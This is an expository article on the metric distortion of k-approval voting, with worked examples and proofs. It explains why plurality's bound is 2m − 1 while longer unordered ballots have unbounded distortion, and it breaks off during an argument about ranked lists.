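# The distortion of k-approval voting and how it depends on k

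## Metric elections and how distortion measures welfare loss

In k-approval voting, each voter names exactly k candidates, in no order, and the candidate named by the most voters wins. Plurality is the case k = 1, where each voter names one favourite. When each voter names all the candidates but one, she in effect votes against the one she likes least, and the rule is called veto.

Distortion is one way to grade voting rules. Each candidate is assumed to impose some cost on each voter, and a rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total cost to that of the best available candidate. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Procaccia and Rosenschein, who defined it in 2006 for voters with general utilities, which are numbers for how much each voter values each candidate. *Approximating Optimal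 Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) introduced the metric version, in which cost is the distance between voter and candidate.

### Nine voters on a line

Suppose candidates A, B and C are at positions 0, 5 and 9 on a street. The positions could be sites for a library or points on a left-right political scale. Four voters live at 1, three at 5 and two at 8, and each prefers the nearer of any two candidates.

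| Voters | Position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | C, B, A |
| Total over all 9 | | 35 | 22 | 46 | |

Under plurality A wins with four votes, against three for B and two for C. But the voters' distances to A add up to 35 and their distances to B to only 22, so the electorate ends up about 1.6 times as far from its winner as it needed to be. If each voter names two candidates, all nine name B, and B wins. (Other positions would favour plurality, so this one street is no argument for k = 2.)

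This is a small metric election. In a metric election, voters and candidates are points in a metric space, and each voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones. A metric space is any collection of points with distances that are never negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A line is the simplest case, but a space with one dimension for each political issue also qualifies, as do spaces that cannot be drawn. In the literature, different points can be at distance zero, so a voter and a candidate can share a location.

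The social cost of a candidate c is the sum of the distances from all n voters to c:

SC(c) = d(1, c) + d(2, c) + … + d(n, c).

Adding distances this way treats one unit of distance as the same burden for everyone. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl acknowledge that such comparisons between people make no sense in some settings, and anyone who rejects them altogether will find distortion of little use.

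### What the votes leave open

The votes contain each voter's ranking of the candidates, or only part of it, but not the distances. A metric is consistent with the votes if no voter ranks a farther candidate above a nearer one. Voters may rank equally distant candidates in either order. Many metrics can be consistent with the same votes, and the best candidate under one can be a poor choice under another.

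The same nine rankings can come from different positions on the street, and the best candidate depends on those positions. In one arrangement, A is at 0, B and C are both at 5, the four voters who rank A first are at 2.5, and the other five are at 5. B's social cost is then 4 × 2.5 = 10 and A's is 10 + 5 × 5 = 35, or 3.5 times as much. If A's four voters are instead at 0 and the other five at 2.5, A's social cost drops to 12.5 and B's rises to 32.5, which makes A the best candidate and B's social cost 2.6 times A's.

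Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl showed that any candidate can be the best one under some metric that fits the votes, unless the candidate is Pareto-dominated, meaning that every voter prefers the same rival. They also showed that every possible set of rankings fits some metric. One such metric gives each voter distances between 1 and 2 to the candidates, increasing down her ranking, and puts every other pair of points at distance 1. No distance exceeds 2 and any two add up to at least 2, so the triangle inequality holds. The metric assumption therefore rules out no set of rankings, whereas assuming that voters and candidates lie on a line would rule out some.

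Since the right winner is out of reach, the question becomes how wrong a rule can go. Write w for the winner and o for the candidate with the lowest social cost. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

SC(w) / SC(o)

over all elections and all metrics that fit the votes, or the limit that this ratio approaches if no single election attains it. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best candidate. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, spell out the usual conventions for a best candidate whose social cost is zero: the ratio is 1 if the winner's cost is zero too, and infinite otherwise. When candidates tie for first place, the worst of them counts.

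The problem is far more tractable with distances than with general utilities. If voters' utilities can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 for each voter, plurality has a distortion of order m², where m is the number of candidates. The upper bound holds because at least n/m of the n voters put the winner first, and each of them values the winner at 1/m or more. The winner's total value is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. According to the 2021 survey, no deterministic rule achieves a better order of growth. Distortion can be this high because one voter's utilities don't constrain another's. Distances in a metric space do constrain each other, since a voter close to o cannot be much farther from w than o is.

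### k-approval as a scoring rule, and sincere voters

A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking and elects the candidate with the most points. k-approval is the scoring rule with points (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), where the first k entries are ones. Plurality is the case k = 1, and veto is the case k = m − 1. Voters don't have to rank the candidates, because the rule uses only the set of each voter's top k.

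Fixing k also means that, apart from ties, each voter has only one sincere ballot, which approves her k nearest candidates. In ordinary approval voting she may approve as many candidates as she likes, and Frank and Peters point out that her ballot is sincere whenever she approves everyone above any point she chooses in her ranking.

The standard results assume that voters are sincere in this sense. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl state this assumption in a footnote and leave untruthful voters to future work. The restriction matters because strategic voting can affect welfare. In *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) simulated small electorates in which one voter casts whatever ballot gets her the best result. The strategic ballot usually lowered welfare. Plurality was among the few rules under which it consistently raised welfare, though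 plurality still ranked at or near the bottom in most of their simulations.

### The supporting share and the bound 2/s − 1

Most of what anyone can prove about the distortion of k-approval goes through a single number, the fraction of voters who prefer the winner w to the best candidate o. Call it the supporting share, s. If s is greater than zero, then

SC(w) / SC(o) ≤ 2/s − 1.

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl state this as a lemma in a slightly different form. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let D be the distance between w and o.

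First consider the sn voters who prefer w. Each of them is at least as close to w as to o. The route from w to o through such a voter has length d(i, w) + d(i, o), which is at least D, and the second leg is the longer one or equal to the first. So each of these voters is at least D/2 away from o. Adding them up gives

SC(o) ≥ sn · D/2, or equivalently nD ≤ 2 SC(o)/s.

Next compare the two social costs voter by voter. Those who prefer w pay no more for w than for o. Each of the remaining (1 − s)n voters could reach w by going to o first and then travelling D, so she pays at most D extra. Hence

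SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + (1 − s)nD.

Since nD is at most 2 SC(o)/s, the right-hand side is at most SC(o) · (1 + 2(1 − s)/s), which simplifies to SC(o) · (2/s − 1). If SC(o) = 0, the first step implies that D = 0, so both candidates have zero social cost.

The inequality is the best possible for a given s unless we know more about the election, because both steps of the proof become equalities when the voters who prefer w are halfway between the two candidates and everyone else is at o. The second arrangement of the street was an example, with s = 4/9 and a ratio of 3.5. The table gives the corresponding costs for 100 voters when w and o are 2 apart.

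| Supporting share s | Voters halfway | Voters at o | SC(o) | SC(w) | Ratio 2/s − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| 1/5 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 199 | 199 |

So to bound a rule's distortion, it is enough to find a positive lower bound on its winner's supporting share s against every rival. A candidate who beats or ties each rival in a head-to-head majority vote has s ≥ 1/2, so the distortion is at most 3. A plurality winner is the first choice of at least a 1/m fraction of voters, which gives a bound of 2m − 1. If a rule can elect a candidate whom nobody prefers to o, then s = 0 and the inequality gives no bound.

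### No deterministic rule does better than 3

A ratio of 3 for a majority winner may look like slack in the argument. It isn't, as a two-candidate election in the 2015 paper shows. Suppose half the voters prefer one candidate and half prefer the other. A deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, must still elect somebody. Call that candidate w and the loser o, and choose the distances afterwards, as follows:

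- the n/2 voters who prefer o sit exactly at o, at distance 0 from o and 2 from w;
- the n/2 voters who prefer w sit just on w's side of the midpoint, at distance 1 + ε from o and 1 − ε from w, where ε is a small positive number.

The social cost of o is (1 + ε)n/2, and that of w is 2 · n/2 + (1 − ε)n/2 = (3 − ε)n/2. Their ratio is (3 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 2.64 for ε = 0.1, 2.96 for ε = 0.01, and approaches 3 as ε shrinks. If the rule had elected o instead, the mirror image of this arrangement would have given the same ratio. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives the example with just two voters.

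Adding candidates does not lower the bound. If the extra candidates are very far from every voter, all voters rank them last, and a rule that elects one of them does even worse. The bound therefore applies to k-approval for every k and every number of candidates. Majority vote achieves a distortion of 3 with two candidates, and *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) recounts how later researchers found deterministic rules that achieve it for any number of candidates.

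The example depends on fixing the distances after the winner is known, so choosing the winner at random weakens it. Anshelevich and Postl (2016) observe in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* that if a coin toss decides the tied election, the expected cost in the arrangement above is only twice the optimum. k-approval does not use randomness, except perhaps to break ties.

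### How to read a worst-case ratio

Low distortion is a strong guarantee because it covers every electorate and every metric that fits the votes, including metrics that no political scientist would find plausible. Cai and colleagues defend the framework by arguing that nobody has to believe that a particular metric describes political opinion, because a rule with low distortion has to do tolerably well under all of them.

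A high distortion is weaker evidence, because it shows only that at least one bad election exists, not how often similar ones would occur. In the table's bad elections, w's supporters are indifferent, or nearly so, between w and o, while everyone else finds o perfect. Anshelevich and Postl remark that many worst-case examples rely on voters who barely prefer their first choice to the best candidate. If the 50 halfway voters in the first row moved to w, the two candidates would have the same total distance to the voters, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 3.

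A ratio can also exaggerate welfare loss. Between the first and last rows of the table, the ratio rises from 3 to 199, but the extra distance for the average voter rises only from 1 to 1.98. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from the denominator, because o's average distance from voters falls almost to zero. Distortion measures only proportional loss, so it treats 199 as about sixty-six times as bad as 3, which may not suit a reader who cares about absolute loss.

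Simulations give some idea of how far typical distortion falls below the worst case. In *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, Frank and Lederer (2024) drew 1,000 sets of rankings for each combination of 14 probability models, three numbers of candidates and a range of electorate sizes up to 201, and computed the distortion of five rules that elect by lottery. The averages mostly fell between 2 and 2.5, while the rules' worst-case guarantees run from about 2.75 to 4. Two rules with worst cases of 3 and 4 had almost the same average distortion. Even these averages are pessimistic, because Frank and Lederer assumed the least favourable metric for each set of rankings. None of the five rules is k-approval, so the results show only how loose worst-case bounds can be.

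The ranking of rules can also change. With general utilities, no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion that grows more slowly than plurality's m². But *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that plurality does much worse than Copeland's rule and Borda's rule when voters' rankings reflect their utilities only with random error. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head majority wins, and Borda's is a scoring rule whose points fall by one with each position.

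Ianovski and colleagues placed ten voters and up to 100 candidates at random on a line, in a square and in a five-dimensional cube, and let one voter act strategically. On the line and in the square, with more than about a dozen candidates, having voters approve half of them gave the highest welfare of the 15 scoring rules tested, while plurality and 5-approval did poorly. Plurality is safer by worst-case distortion, which is bounded for plurality with any fixed number of candidates but unbounded when voters approve half of them. These results aren't strictly comparable, because Ianovski and colleagues scored winners by their positions in the voters' rankings and not by distance. Random placement in a cube also tends to produce central candidates whom most voters rank in their top half, which favors long lists of approvals.

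## Why the guarantee disappears when voters approve two or more candidates

Under plurality, each voter names only her favourite, so a vote for w means that she prefers w to the best candidate, o. Under 2-approval, a ballot can name both w and o, and each receives one point whichever of them the voter prefers. A candidate can therefore win with approvals from every voter even though almost all of them prefer o. For this reason, k-approval lacks the guarantee that plurality has for any fixed number of candidates when k is at least 2.

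### Plurality: at most 2m − 1

A plurality winner has at least n/m first-choice votes, so the supporting share s is at least 1/m. The bound 2/s − 1 is therefore at most 2m − 1, however many people vote.

Some elections reach this bound. Suppose there are five candidates and 100 voters. Candidate o and three others are at one point, and w is at distance 2 from them. Eighty voters are at the same point as o and split evenly among the four candidates there, giving each 20 votes. The other 20 voters are halfway between the two points, at distance 1 from every candidate, and vote for w. All five candidates tie with 20 votes, and w may win the tie-break. The halfway voters add 20 to each candidate's social cost, and the other 80 voters add 160 to w's alone, so the social cost is 20 for o and 180 for w. The ratio is 9, which is 2m − 1 for m = 5. The same construction with m candidates and a fraction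 1/m of the voters halfway gives a ratio of 2m − 1.

The example uses a tie for convenience. Anshelevich and colleagues, who proved the bound in 2015, point out that adding one voter at the midpoint makes w the only winner. The costs are then 21 and 181, and the ratio falls to about 8.6, but this drop gets smaller as the number of voters grows. With 2,001 voters at the midpoint and 8,000 at the crowded point, the ratio is 8.996.

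Plurality fails here because 80 voters split their votes among the four candidates at the crowded point, any of whom would suit them all perfectly. Letting each voter approve two candidates would solve this problem, and people who want longer ballots often have elections like this one in mind. The 80 voters would give 160 approvals to their four candidates, so at least one of the four would get 40 or more, while w would still have only 20.

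The contrast between plurality and longer ballots depends on measuring a candidate by the sum of the voters' distances. Anshelevich and colleagues show that if the median voter's distance is used instead, plurality's distortion is also unbounded once there are three or more candidates. In the election just described, the median voter is at distance 0 from o and 2 from w.

### Two or more names: 2n − 1

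If a k-approval winner w gets more approvals than o, at least one voter must prefer w to o. Each voter approves her k nearest candidates, so if every voter preferred o to w, every ballot naming w would also name o, and w could at best tie with o. When w beats o, the share s of voters who prefer w to o is therefore at least 1/n, and the ratio is at most 2n − 1.

The winner may have only one supporter. *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (Skowron and Elkind, 2017) gives an example in which the voters and candidates are points on a line. Candidate o is at 1 and all the other candidates are at −1. Of the n voters, n − 1 are at 1 and one is at 0.

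Each voter at 1 names o. She must then fill the rest of her ballot, and every remaining candidate is at distance 2. Suppose these voters all put w next. The voter at 0 is at distance 1 from everybody, and she ranks all the candidates at −1 ahead of o, beginning with w. She never gets as far as o unless k = m. The count is n approvals for w and n − 1 for o. The social costs are

SC(o) = 1 and SC(w) = 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1.

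So the bound is exact. With 100 voters and five candidates, labelled o, w, x, y and z in the order the voters at 1 rank them, the approvals are as follows.

| Names per ballot | o | w | x | y | z | Who can win | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | o | 1 |
| 2 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | w | 199 |
| 3 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | w or x | 199 |
| 4 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | w, x or y | 199 |
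| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | anyone | 1 or 199 |

For k = 3 and k = 4, some candidates tie, but only with others at the same point, so the way ties are broken doesn't matter. The worst-case distortion over all elections with these numbers of voters and candidates is 9 for plurality and 199 for 2-, 3- and 4-approval. The bound is the same for every k from 2 to m − 1.

The kind of election that goes wrong does change with k. Under 2-approval, w gets approvals from o's voters only if they rank w second. Under veto, which is k = 4 here, they only have to rank someone other than w last. Veto is stricter for the dissenting voter, who must rank o last to withhold her approval, whereas under 2-approval she only has to prefer any two candidates to o. In the veto row of the table, 99 voters reject z and one rejects o, which is enough to defeat o because the other three candidates have no rejections.

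Skowron and Elkind use the same line to recover the bound for plurality, varying how many candidates are placed near o. When m − 1 candidates are near o, they split the vote and plurality fails. When o has no other candidate nearby, the rule still requires o's voters at 1 to approve more than one candidate, so their remaining approvals go to distant candidates.

A separate calculation confirms the figure for k = 2. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, found an exact formula for how bad a candidate can be when each ballot lists two names in order. Let t be the fraction of voters who name w. For each rival c, let a be the fraction whose ballots show that they prefer w to c, and let f be the fraction who rank c first. The worst possible ratio for w is 1 plus twice the larger of

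(1 − t)/t and the highest value of (1 − a)/(1 − f) over all rivals c.

In the line election every voter names w, so t = 1 and the first quantity is zero. Approval counts alone therefore show no problem with w. But against o, a is 0.01 and f is 0.99, so the second quantity is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the ratio is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199. When ballots have only one name, the formula reduces to 2/t − 1. A plurality winner has t of at least 1/m, so this gives the bound of 2m − 1 again.

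### How the weight of second place matters

The jump from k = 1 to k = 2 looks abrupt because k is a whole number. Skowron and Elkind's argument covers every scoring rule that gives first and second place equal points, and their calculation also shows what happens when second place gets slightly fewer points.

Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place earns q points and last place earns nothing. On the same line, with o alone at 1, each voter at 1 gives o one point and w q points, while each voter at 0 gives w one point and o none. Then w wins against o whenever the voters at 1 number fewer than 1/(1 − q) times the voters at 0, and the cost ratio can come as close as we like to

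1 + 2/(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 this is 5. It rises to 21 for q = 0.9 and 201 for q = 0.99, and it has no limit as q approaches 1. These are only lower bounds on the distortion of such rules, since other elections may be worse for them. For example, plurality has q = 0, for which the formula gives 3, but the vote-splitting example gives 2m − 1. Still, the formula isolates the harm done by giving weight to second choices. If a first choice counts even slightly more than a second choice, o's voters can outweigh a small enough group of dissenters. Under k-approval the two count the same, so o's 99 first choices give o no advantage over a candidate whom the same 99 people put second.

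The difference between the rules vanishes in some small elections. With two candidates, k can only be 1, so plurality and veto are both majority vote, with a distortion of 3. Plurality's worst case is also 2n − 1 if there are no more voters than candidates, because each voter can then have a different favourite. For example, if five committee members choose among ten proposals, four members and their favourites can be at one point, with the fifth member halfway between that point and w. The total cost is then 1 for a proposal at that point and 9 for w. Plurality has the better guarantee only when voters outnumber candidates, as they do in nearly every public election.

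### Measuring the danger in shares of the electorate

The ratio depends on the share of voters who prefer the winner, although the formula 2n − 1 can suggest that k-approval gets worse as more people vote. In the line election, one voter in 100 stands halfway, and the ratio is 199. Suppose instead that there are a million voters, with 10,000 at the midpoint and 990,000 at o. Everyone names w, and 99% name o. The social cost of o is 10,000 and that of w is 10,000 + 2 × 990,000 = 1,990,000, so the ratio is again 199. It is the same for any electorate in which 1% of the voters stand halfway and the rest stand at o.

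In a larger electorate, the group that decides the election can be a smaller share of the voters. With a million voters, it can be as small as one person, or 0.0001% of them, and if everyone else stands at o the ratio is 1,999,999. This can happen with any fixed number of candidates, provided there are at least three. The bound for plurality works because the winner's share of first choices can't fall below 1/m, but the supporting share of a k-approval winner has no comparable minimum.

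The result of a particular election can still limit the ratio. Anyone who approves w but not o must prefer w to o. If w leads o by some number of approvals, at least that many voters approved w but not o, since ballots that name both or neither don't affect the lead. So when the winner leads every rival by 10% of the electorate, s, the share of voters who prefer w to o, is at least 0.1 and the ratio is at most 19, for any k. In the line elections, w's lead over o is only as large as the group at the midpoint, which is 1% of the voters in the examples with a ratio of 199. Distortion is the worst case over all elections, and the rule can't ensure that the winner's lead will be large.

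### Why some papers give 2n − 1 and others infinity

Anshelevich and colleagues list the distortion of k-approval and veto as 2n − 1. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, list it as ∞, and Frank and Peters likewise call the distortion of approving a fixed number of top candidates unbounded. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, write that the distortion of plurality, Borda, k-approval and veto increases linearly with the number of voters or candidates. This is true, but they don't specify which rules' distortion grows with the number of voters and which with the number of candidates.

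The same sequence of elections can give a distortion of 2n − 1 or ∞, depending mostly on whether distortion is stated as a function of the number of voters, n, or the number of candidates, m. Gkatzelis and colleagues use m and take the worst case over any number of voters. They argue that real elections usually have few candidates but may have a great many voters, so a guarantee that weakens with every additional voter is of little use. Skowron and Elkind make the same choice for much the same reason. For a fixed m of at least 3, 2n − 1 grows without bound as n increases, so the distortion is infinite.

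Ties are a more substantial difference, because they can make the ratio infinite without a large electorate. Suppose there are three candidates and every voter is located at o, with w next nearest and c farthest away. Under 2-approval, all n ballots name o and w, so the two candidates tie. If the tie goes to w, the winner has a positive social cost while o's is zero, and the ratio is infinite even with a single voter. Because w is Pareto-dominated, the supporting share s is zero and the inequality 2/s − 1 gives no finite bound.

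Whether this counts against the rule depends on the convention for ties. Pierczyński and Skowron break ties by a fixed order of the candidates, which may favour w. Frank and Peters count the worst of the tied winners. Under both conventions the distortion is infinite for every electorate size, so 2n − 1 is not a valid upper bound. The finite bound holds only if the tie-break never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate. Such a tie-break is always possible, because any candidate whom every voter prefers to a tied winner is also tied.

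Making that choice takes information that k-approval ballots may not contain. Anshelevich and colleagues treat a voting rule as a function of complete rankings, so in their setting the tie-break could use the fact that everyone prefers o to w. A returning officer who holds n identical ballots listing o and w in no order can't tell which candidate the voters prefer. Tossing a coin still gives an infinite average ratio, because there is an even chance that the ratio is infinite. Strictly speaking, then, 2n − 1 is the distortion of k-approval together with a tie-break that uses more information than the ballots contain. The line example with k = 2 doesn't need a tie-break, because w wins outright.

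The extreme case is k = m. If every voter has to approve every candidate, all candidates get n approvals and the ballots contain no information about voters' preferences. Anshelevich and colleagues exclude this case by requiring k to be less than m, while Pierczyński and Skowron allow it. They also give the simplest bad example for ordinary approval voting, in which there are two candidates, all n voters are at the first one and at distance 1 from the second, and everyone approves both. A fixed tie-breaking order that puts the second candidate ahead elects a candidate with social cost n when the other has social cost 0. When k = m, the distortion is that of the tie-breaking rule. For instance, if officials broke the tie by counting first choices, m-approval would be equivalent to plurality, and its distortion would be 2m − 1.

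### Does the example need an indifferent voter?

The voter at 0 decides the election although it makes no difference to her who wins, which raises the question of whether the bound would still hold without voters like her.

The voter doesn't have to be exactly indifferent. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) note in *k-ApprovalVeto* that slightly changing the distances in their own worst-case examples removes any reliance on ties, and the same works here. If the voter moves from 0 to −0.01, she is strictly closer to w, and with 100 voters the costs become 1.01 and 198.99, a ratio of about 197. Her preference is still very slight, so this answers only the objection that the example relies on an exact tie.

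Nearly indifferent voters might abstain, a possibility that Ghodsi and others studied in two-candidate elections, according to the 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues. In the line election with k = 2, abstention by the voter in the middle would not guarantee that o wins. The other 99 ballots would all name o and w, so the two would tie at 99 approvals each. If w won the tie, the ratio would still be 199, counting the abstainer's distances.

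Random error in the voters' rankings is a better objection to this example. The example needs all 99 voters at o to pick w as their second choice from four equally distant candidates. If they rank strictly by distance, placing w slightly closer than x, y and z ensures this. If they choose partly at random among candidates who are almost equally distant, w gets only about a quarter of their second choices and o wins easily. Noise also makes near-ties matter less under plurality, since voters at the midpoint no longer all choose w. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) derives an upper bound for plurality in large electorates that still grows linearly with the number of candidates, but more slowly than it does for exact rankings. For four candidates under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the largest term in that bound is 4.68 at the lowest noise level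 in the paper's table, compared with 7 for exact rankings.

A cleaner test is to assume that every voter is much closer to her first choice than to any other candidate. Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive if her distance to her first choice is at most α times her distance to her second choice, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, this excludes no voters. With α = 0, every voter is at the same point as her first choice, for example when a committee elects one of its own members as chair or researchers vote on one another's grant proposals.

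Plurality gains from this assumption. Let D be the distance between w and o, and let f be the number of voters whose first choice is w. When α = 0, those f voters stand at w. They pay nothing for w and exactly D each for o. The remaining n − f voters pay at most D more for w than for o, so

SC(w) ≤ SC(o) − fD + (n − f)D = SC(o) + (n − 2f)D.

Since SC(o) is at least fD, the ratio is at most 1 + (n − 2f)/f = n/f − 1 when f is at most n/2. If f is larger, w is the best candidate. A plurality winner has f of at least n/m, so the ratio is at most m − 1. For values of α in between, the inequalities that Anshelevich and Postl prove lead to a bound of (1 + α)m − 1 by the same argument. In the vote-splitting example with five candidates, moving the 20 halfway voters to w changes the costs to 40 and 160, and the ratio drops from 9 to 4, which equals m − 1.

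The assumption helps far less for 2-approval, as an example with just three candidates shows. Candidate o is at 0, w is at 1 and c is at 1.9, with 99 voters at o and one at w.

| Voters | Position | Distance to o | Distance to w | Distance to c | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | o, w |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | w, c |
| Total over all 100 | | 1 | 99 | 189 | |

Everybody stands exactly at her first choice, and nobody is indifferent between any two candidates. Yet w wins with 100 approvals against 99 for o and 1 for c. The social costs are 1 and 99, so the ratio is 99, or n − 1 for n voters in general. Plurality would elect o by 99 votes to 1, and with three candidates and voters like these its ratio can never exceed 2. (Off the line, 2-approval can do marginally worse. If the three candidates form a triangle with sides of about 1 and the lone voter stands at c, with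 w slightly closer to her than o, the ratio comes as close to n as we like.)

So the indifferent voter accounts for roughly a factor of two, the difference between 2n − 1 and about n, but not for the growth with n. Decisiveness restricts only a voter's first choice. The 99 voters at o are as decisive as possible, but they still have to approve a second candidate.

The example depends much more on how few candidates are near those voters. In the committee that elects its own chair, the 99 people at o would all be candidates themselves. They would give their two approvals to one another, and none of them would approve w.

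## What a ballot of k names can reveal, unordered or ranked

When k is 2 or more, no method of counting k-approval ballots restores the guarantee, because the ballots don't contain enough information. This rules out, for example, using which names tend to appear together or holding a lottery among the leading candidates.

### Unordered names defeat every rule

Suppose that k = 2 and every voter names a and b. If a rule elects a, all the voters may be at the same point as b, with a at distance 1 and any other candidates farther away. The social cost of b is then 0 and that of a is n, so the ratio is infinite. The ratio can also be infinite if the rule elects b, since all the voters may be at a instead, and electing a third candidate would be worse than electing either. If the voters are only close to b, the ratio is finite but can still be large. For example, it is 1,000 if they are all 0.001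 from b and 1 from a. With longer ballots, the ratio can again be infinite whenever all voters name the same k candidates, because at least one of the k loses and all the voters may be at that candidate's location.

Kempe (2020), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, states that for any type of ballot, if two voters with different first choices can cast the same ballot, every deterministic rule using only those ballots has unbounded distortion. This applies to veto with three or more candidates and would also apply to ballots that list only a second choice.

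Choosing the winner by lottery doesn't solve the problem. When every voter names a and b, at least one of the two wins the lottery with probability 1/2 or less. If all the voters are located at that candidate and the other candidates are at distance 1 or more, the winner's expected social cost is at least n/2, while the best candidate's is 0. Lotteries do much better when officials know first choices, and Kempe gives one whose expected distortion is at most 3 − 2/m.

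Complete agreement on a pair of names is rare, and an infinite ratio is unavoidable only if at least two candidates appear on every ballot. But near agreement can still force a large ratio. Take 100 voters and three candidates, where 98 voters name a and b, one names a and c, and one names b and c. If the rule elects a, suppose that a and c share a point at distance 2 from b, that the voter who named a and c is halfway between the two points, and that the other 99 voters are at b. Then b has a social cost of 1, while a and c each have a social cost of 199. The same example covers the case where the rule elects c, and exchanging the roles of a and b covers the case where it elects b. Every possible winner therefore has a worst-case ratio of at least 199. If the same 100 voters had ranked their two names, officials would know each voter's complete ranking and could guarantee a ratio of 3.

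Silence from half the electorate does less damage than missing order. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, consider a rule with distortion ℓ among the voters who take part, when a fraction ε of the electorate reports nothing. Counting everyone's distances, the distortion is at most

ℓ + (ℓ + 1) · ε/(1 − ε).

With complete rankings from an arbitrary half of the voters, ℓ can be 3, and the bound for the whole electorate is 3 + 4 = 7, whereas unordered pairs from all the voters guarantee no finite bound.

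### With one name, no rule beats 2m − 1

A single name reveals the voter's first choice, which is enough for plurality to guarantee a distortion of at most 2m − 1. The vote-splitting example from the previous section can be adapted to prove that no other deterministic rule does better with the same ballots.

Suppose there are m candidates and m voters, and each voter names a different candidate. Every candidate gets one vote, and the rule elects some candidate w. Suppose also that the other m − 1 candidates and their voters are all at one point, w is at distance 2 from it, and w's only voter is halfway between. Any candidate at the common point has a social cost of 1, while w's is 2(m − 1) + 1 = 2m − 1. With 20 candidates the ratio is 39. If the ballot asks for only one name, a different way of counting can't improve this worst case, so improving it requires asking voters for something else.

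### Ranked lists cannot do better than 2m/k − 1

If voters rank the k names on their ballots, each ballot gives the voter's k nearest candidates in order from nearest to farthest. According to Sun and Zhu, New York City's ballots have room for five ranked names and San Francisco's for ten.

To see what such lists can't achieve, take 20 candidates, 20 voters and k = 5, a profile that Sun and Zhu use in general form. Voter 1 lists candidates 1 to 5 in order, voter 2 lists candidates 2 to 6, and so on around a circle, so that voter 20 lists 20, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every candidate appears on exactly five lists, once in each position. Whoever wins, call that candidate w and choose the distances afterwards:

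- the other 19 candidates share a point, and w is at distance 2 from it;
- the 15 voters who don't list w are at the shared point;
- the five voters who list w are halfway, at distance 1 from every candidate.

The halfway voters are indifferent among all the candidates, so any list fits them. The other voters list only candidates at distance 0. A candidate at the shared point has a social cost of 5, and w has a social cost of 5 + 2 × 15 = 35, a ratio of 7. For general m and k the costs are k and k + 2(m − k), and the ratio is

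2m/k − 1.

This calculation depends only on w appearing on a fraction k/m of the lists, not on the order of the names. Kempe, who first proved the bound, showed that it applies whichever k positions voters report, so it still holds if they are asked for their first, fifth and last choices.

At k = m/2 the formula gives 3, which no deterministic rule can beat even with complete rankings. This leaves open the possibility that half a ranking is as good as a whole one. In a small simulation with 50 voters, up to ten candidates and purely random rankings, Anagnostides and colleagues found that adding the bottom half of the rankings brought no real improvement, though they concede that such rankings are unrealistic.

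### Chains of preference and upper bounds of order m/k

Finding a rule that comes close to 2m/k − 1 is harder, because most lists may omit both of two candidates, and the ballots then need not show enough support for either against the other. A rule therefore can't always find a candidate with a decent supporting share s against every rival, which it would need for the bound 2/s − 1 to apply. Kempe's solution is to compare candidates indirectly, through intermediate candidates.

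Suppose that a fraction α of the voters prefer w to some candidate y, and that a fraction α, possibly different people, prefer y to o. Then SC(w)/SC(o) is at most 2/α + 1. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024), in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a version of this with nothing more than the triangle inequality. Let D be the distance from w to o, and E the distance from y to o. A voter who prefers y to o is at least E/2 away from o, just as in the argument for supporting shares. For a voter j who prefers w to y,

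D ≤ d(j, w) + d(j, o) ≤ d(j, y) + d(j, o) ≤ 2d(j, o) + E,

so she is at least (D − E)/2 away from o. Pair a voter of one kind with a voter of the other, and their distances to o add up to at least D/2. Anyone who belongs to both groups prefers w to o and is at least D/2 away by herself. Altogether SC(o) is at least αn · D/2. No voter pays more than D extra for w, so SC(w) ≤ SC(o) + nD, and the bound follows. Going through y costs surprisingly little, since the bound for direct support of α is 2/α − 1.

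Kempe sets α = k/(3m) and, in effect, defines candidate y as beating candidate z if at least a fraction α of the lists rank y above z or include y and omit z. The average candidate appears on a fraction k/m = 3α of the lists, so some candidate x appears on at least that fraction. Now take the group of candidates who each appear on at least a fraction 2α of the lists. For any two members of the group, at least half of the voters who list the first agree on which of the two is better, so one beats the other. Candidate x also beats everyone outside the group, since at least a fraction α of the voters list x and omit the outsider.

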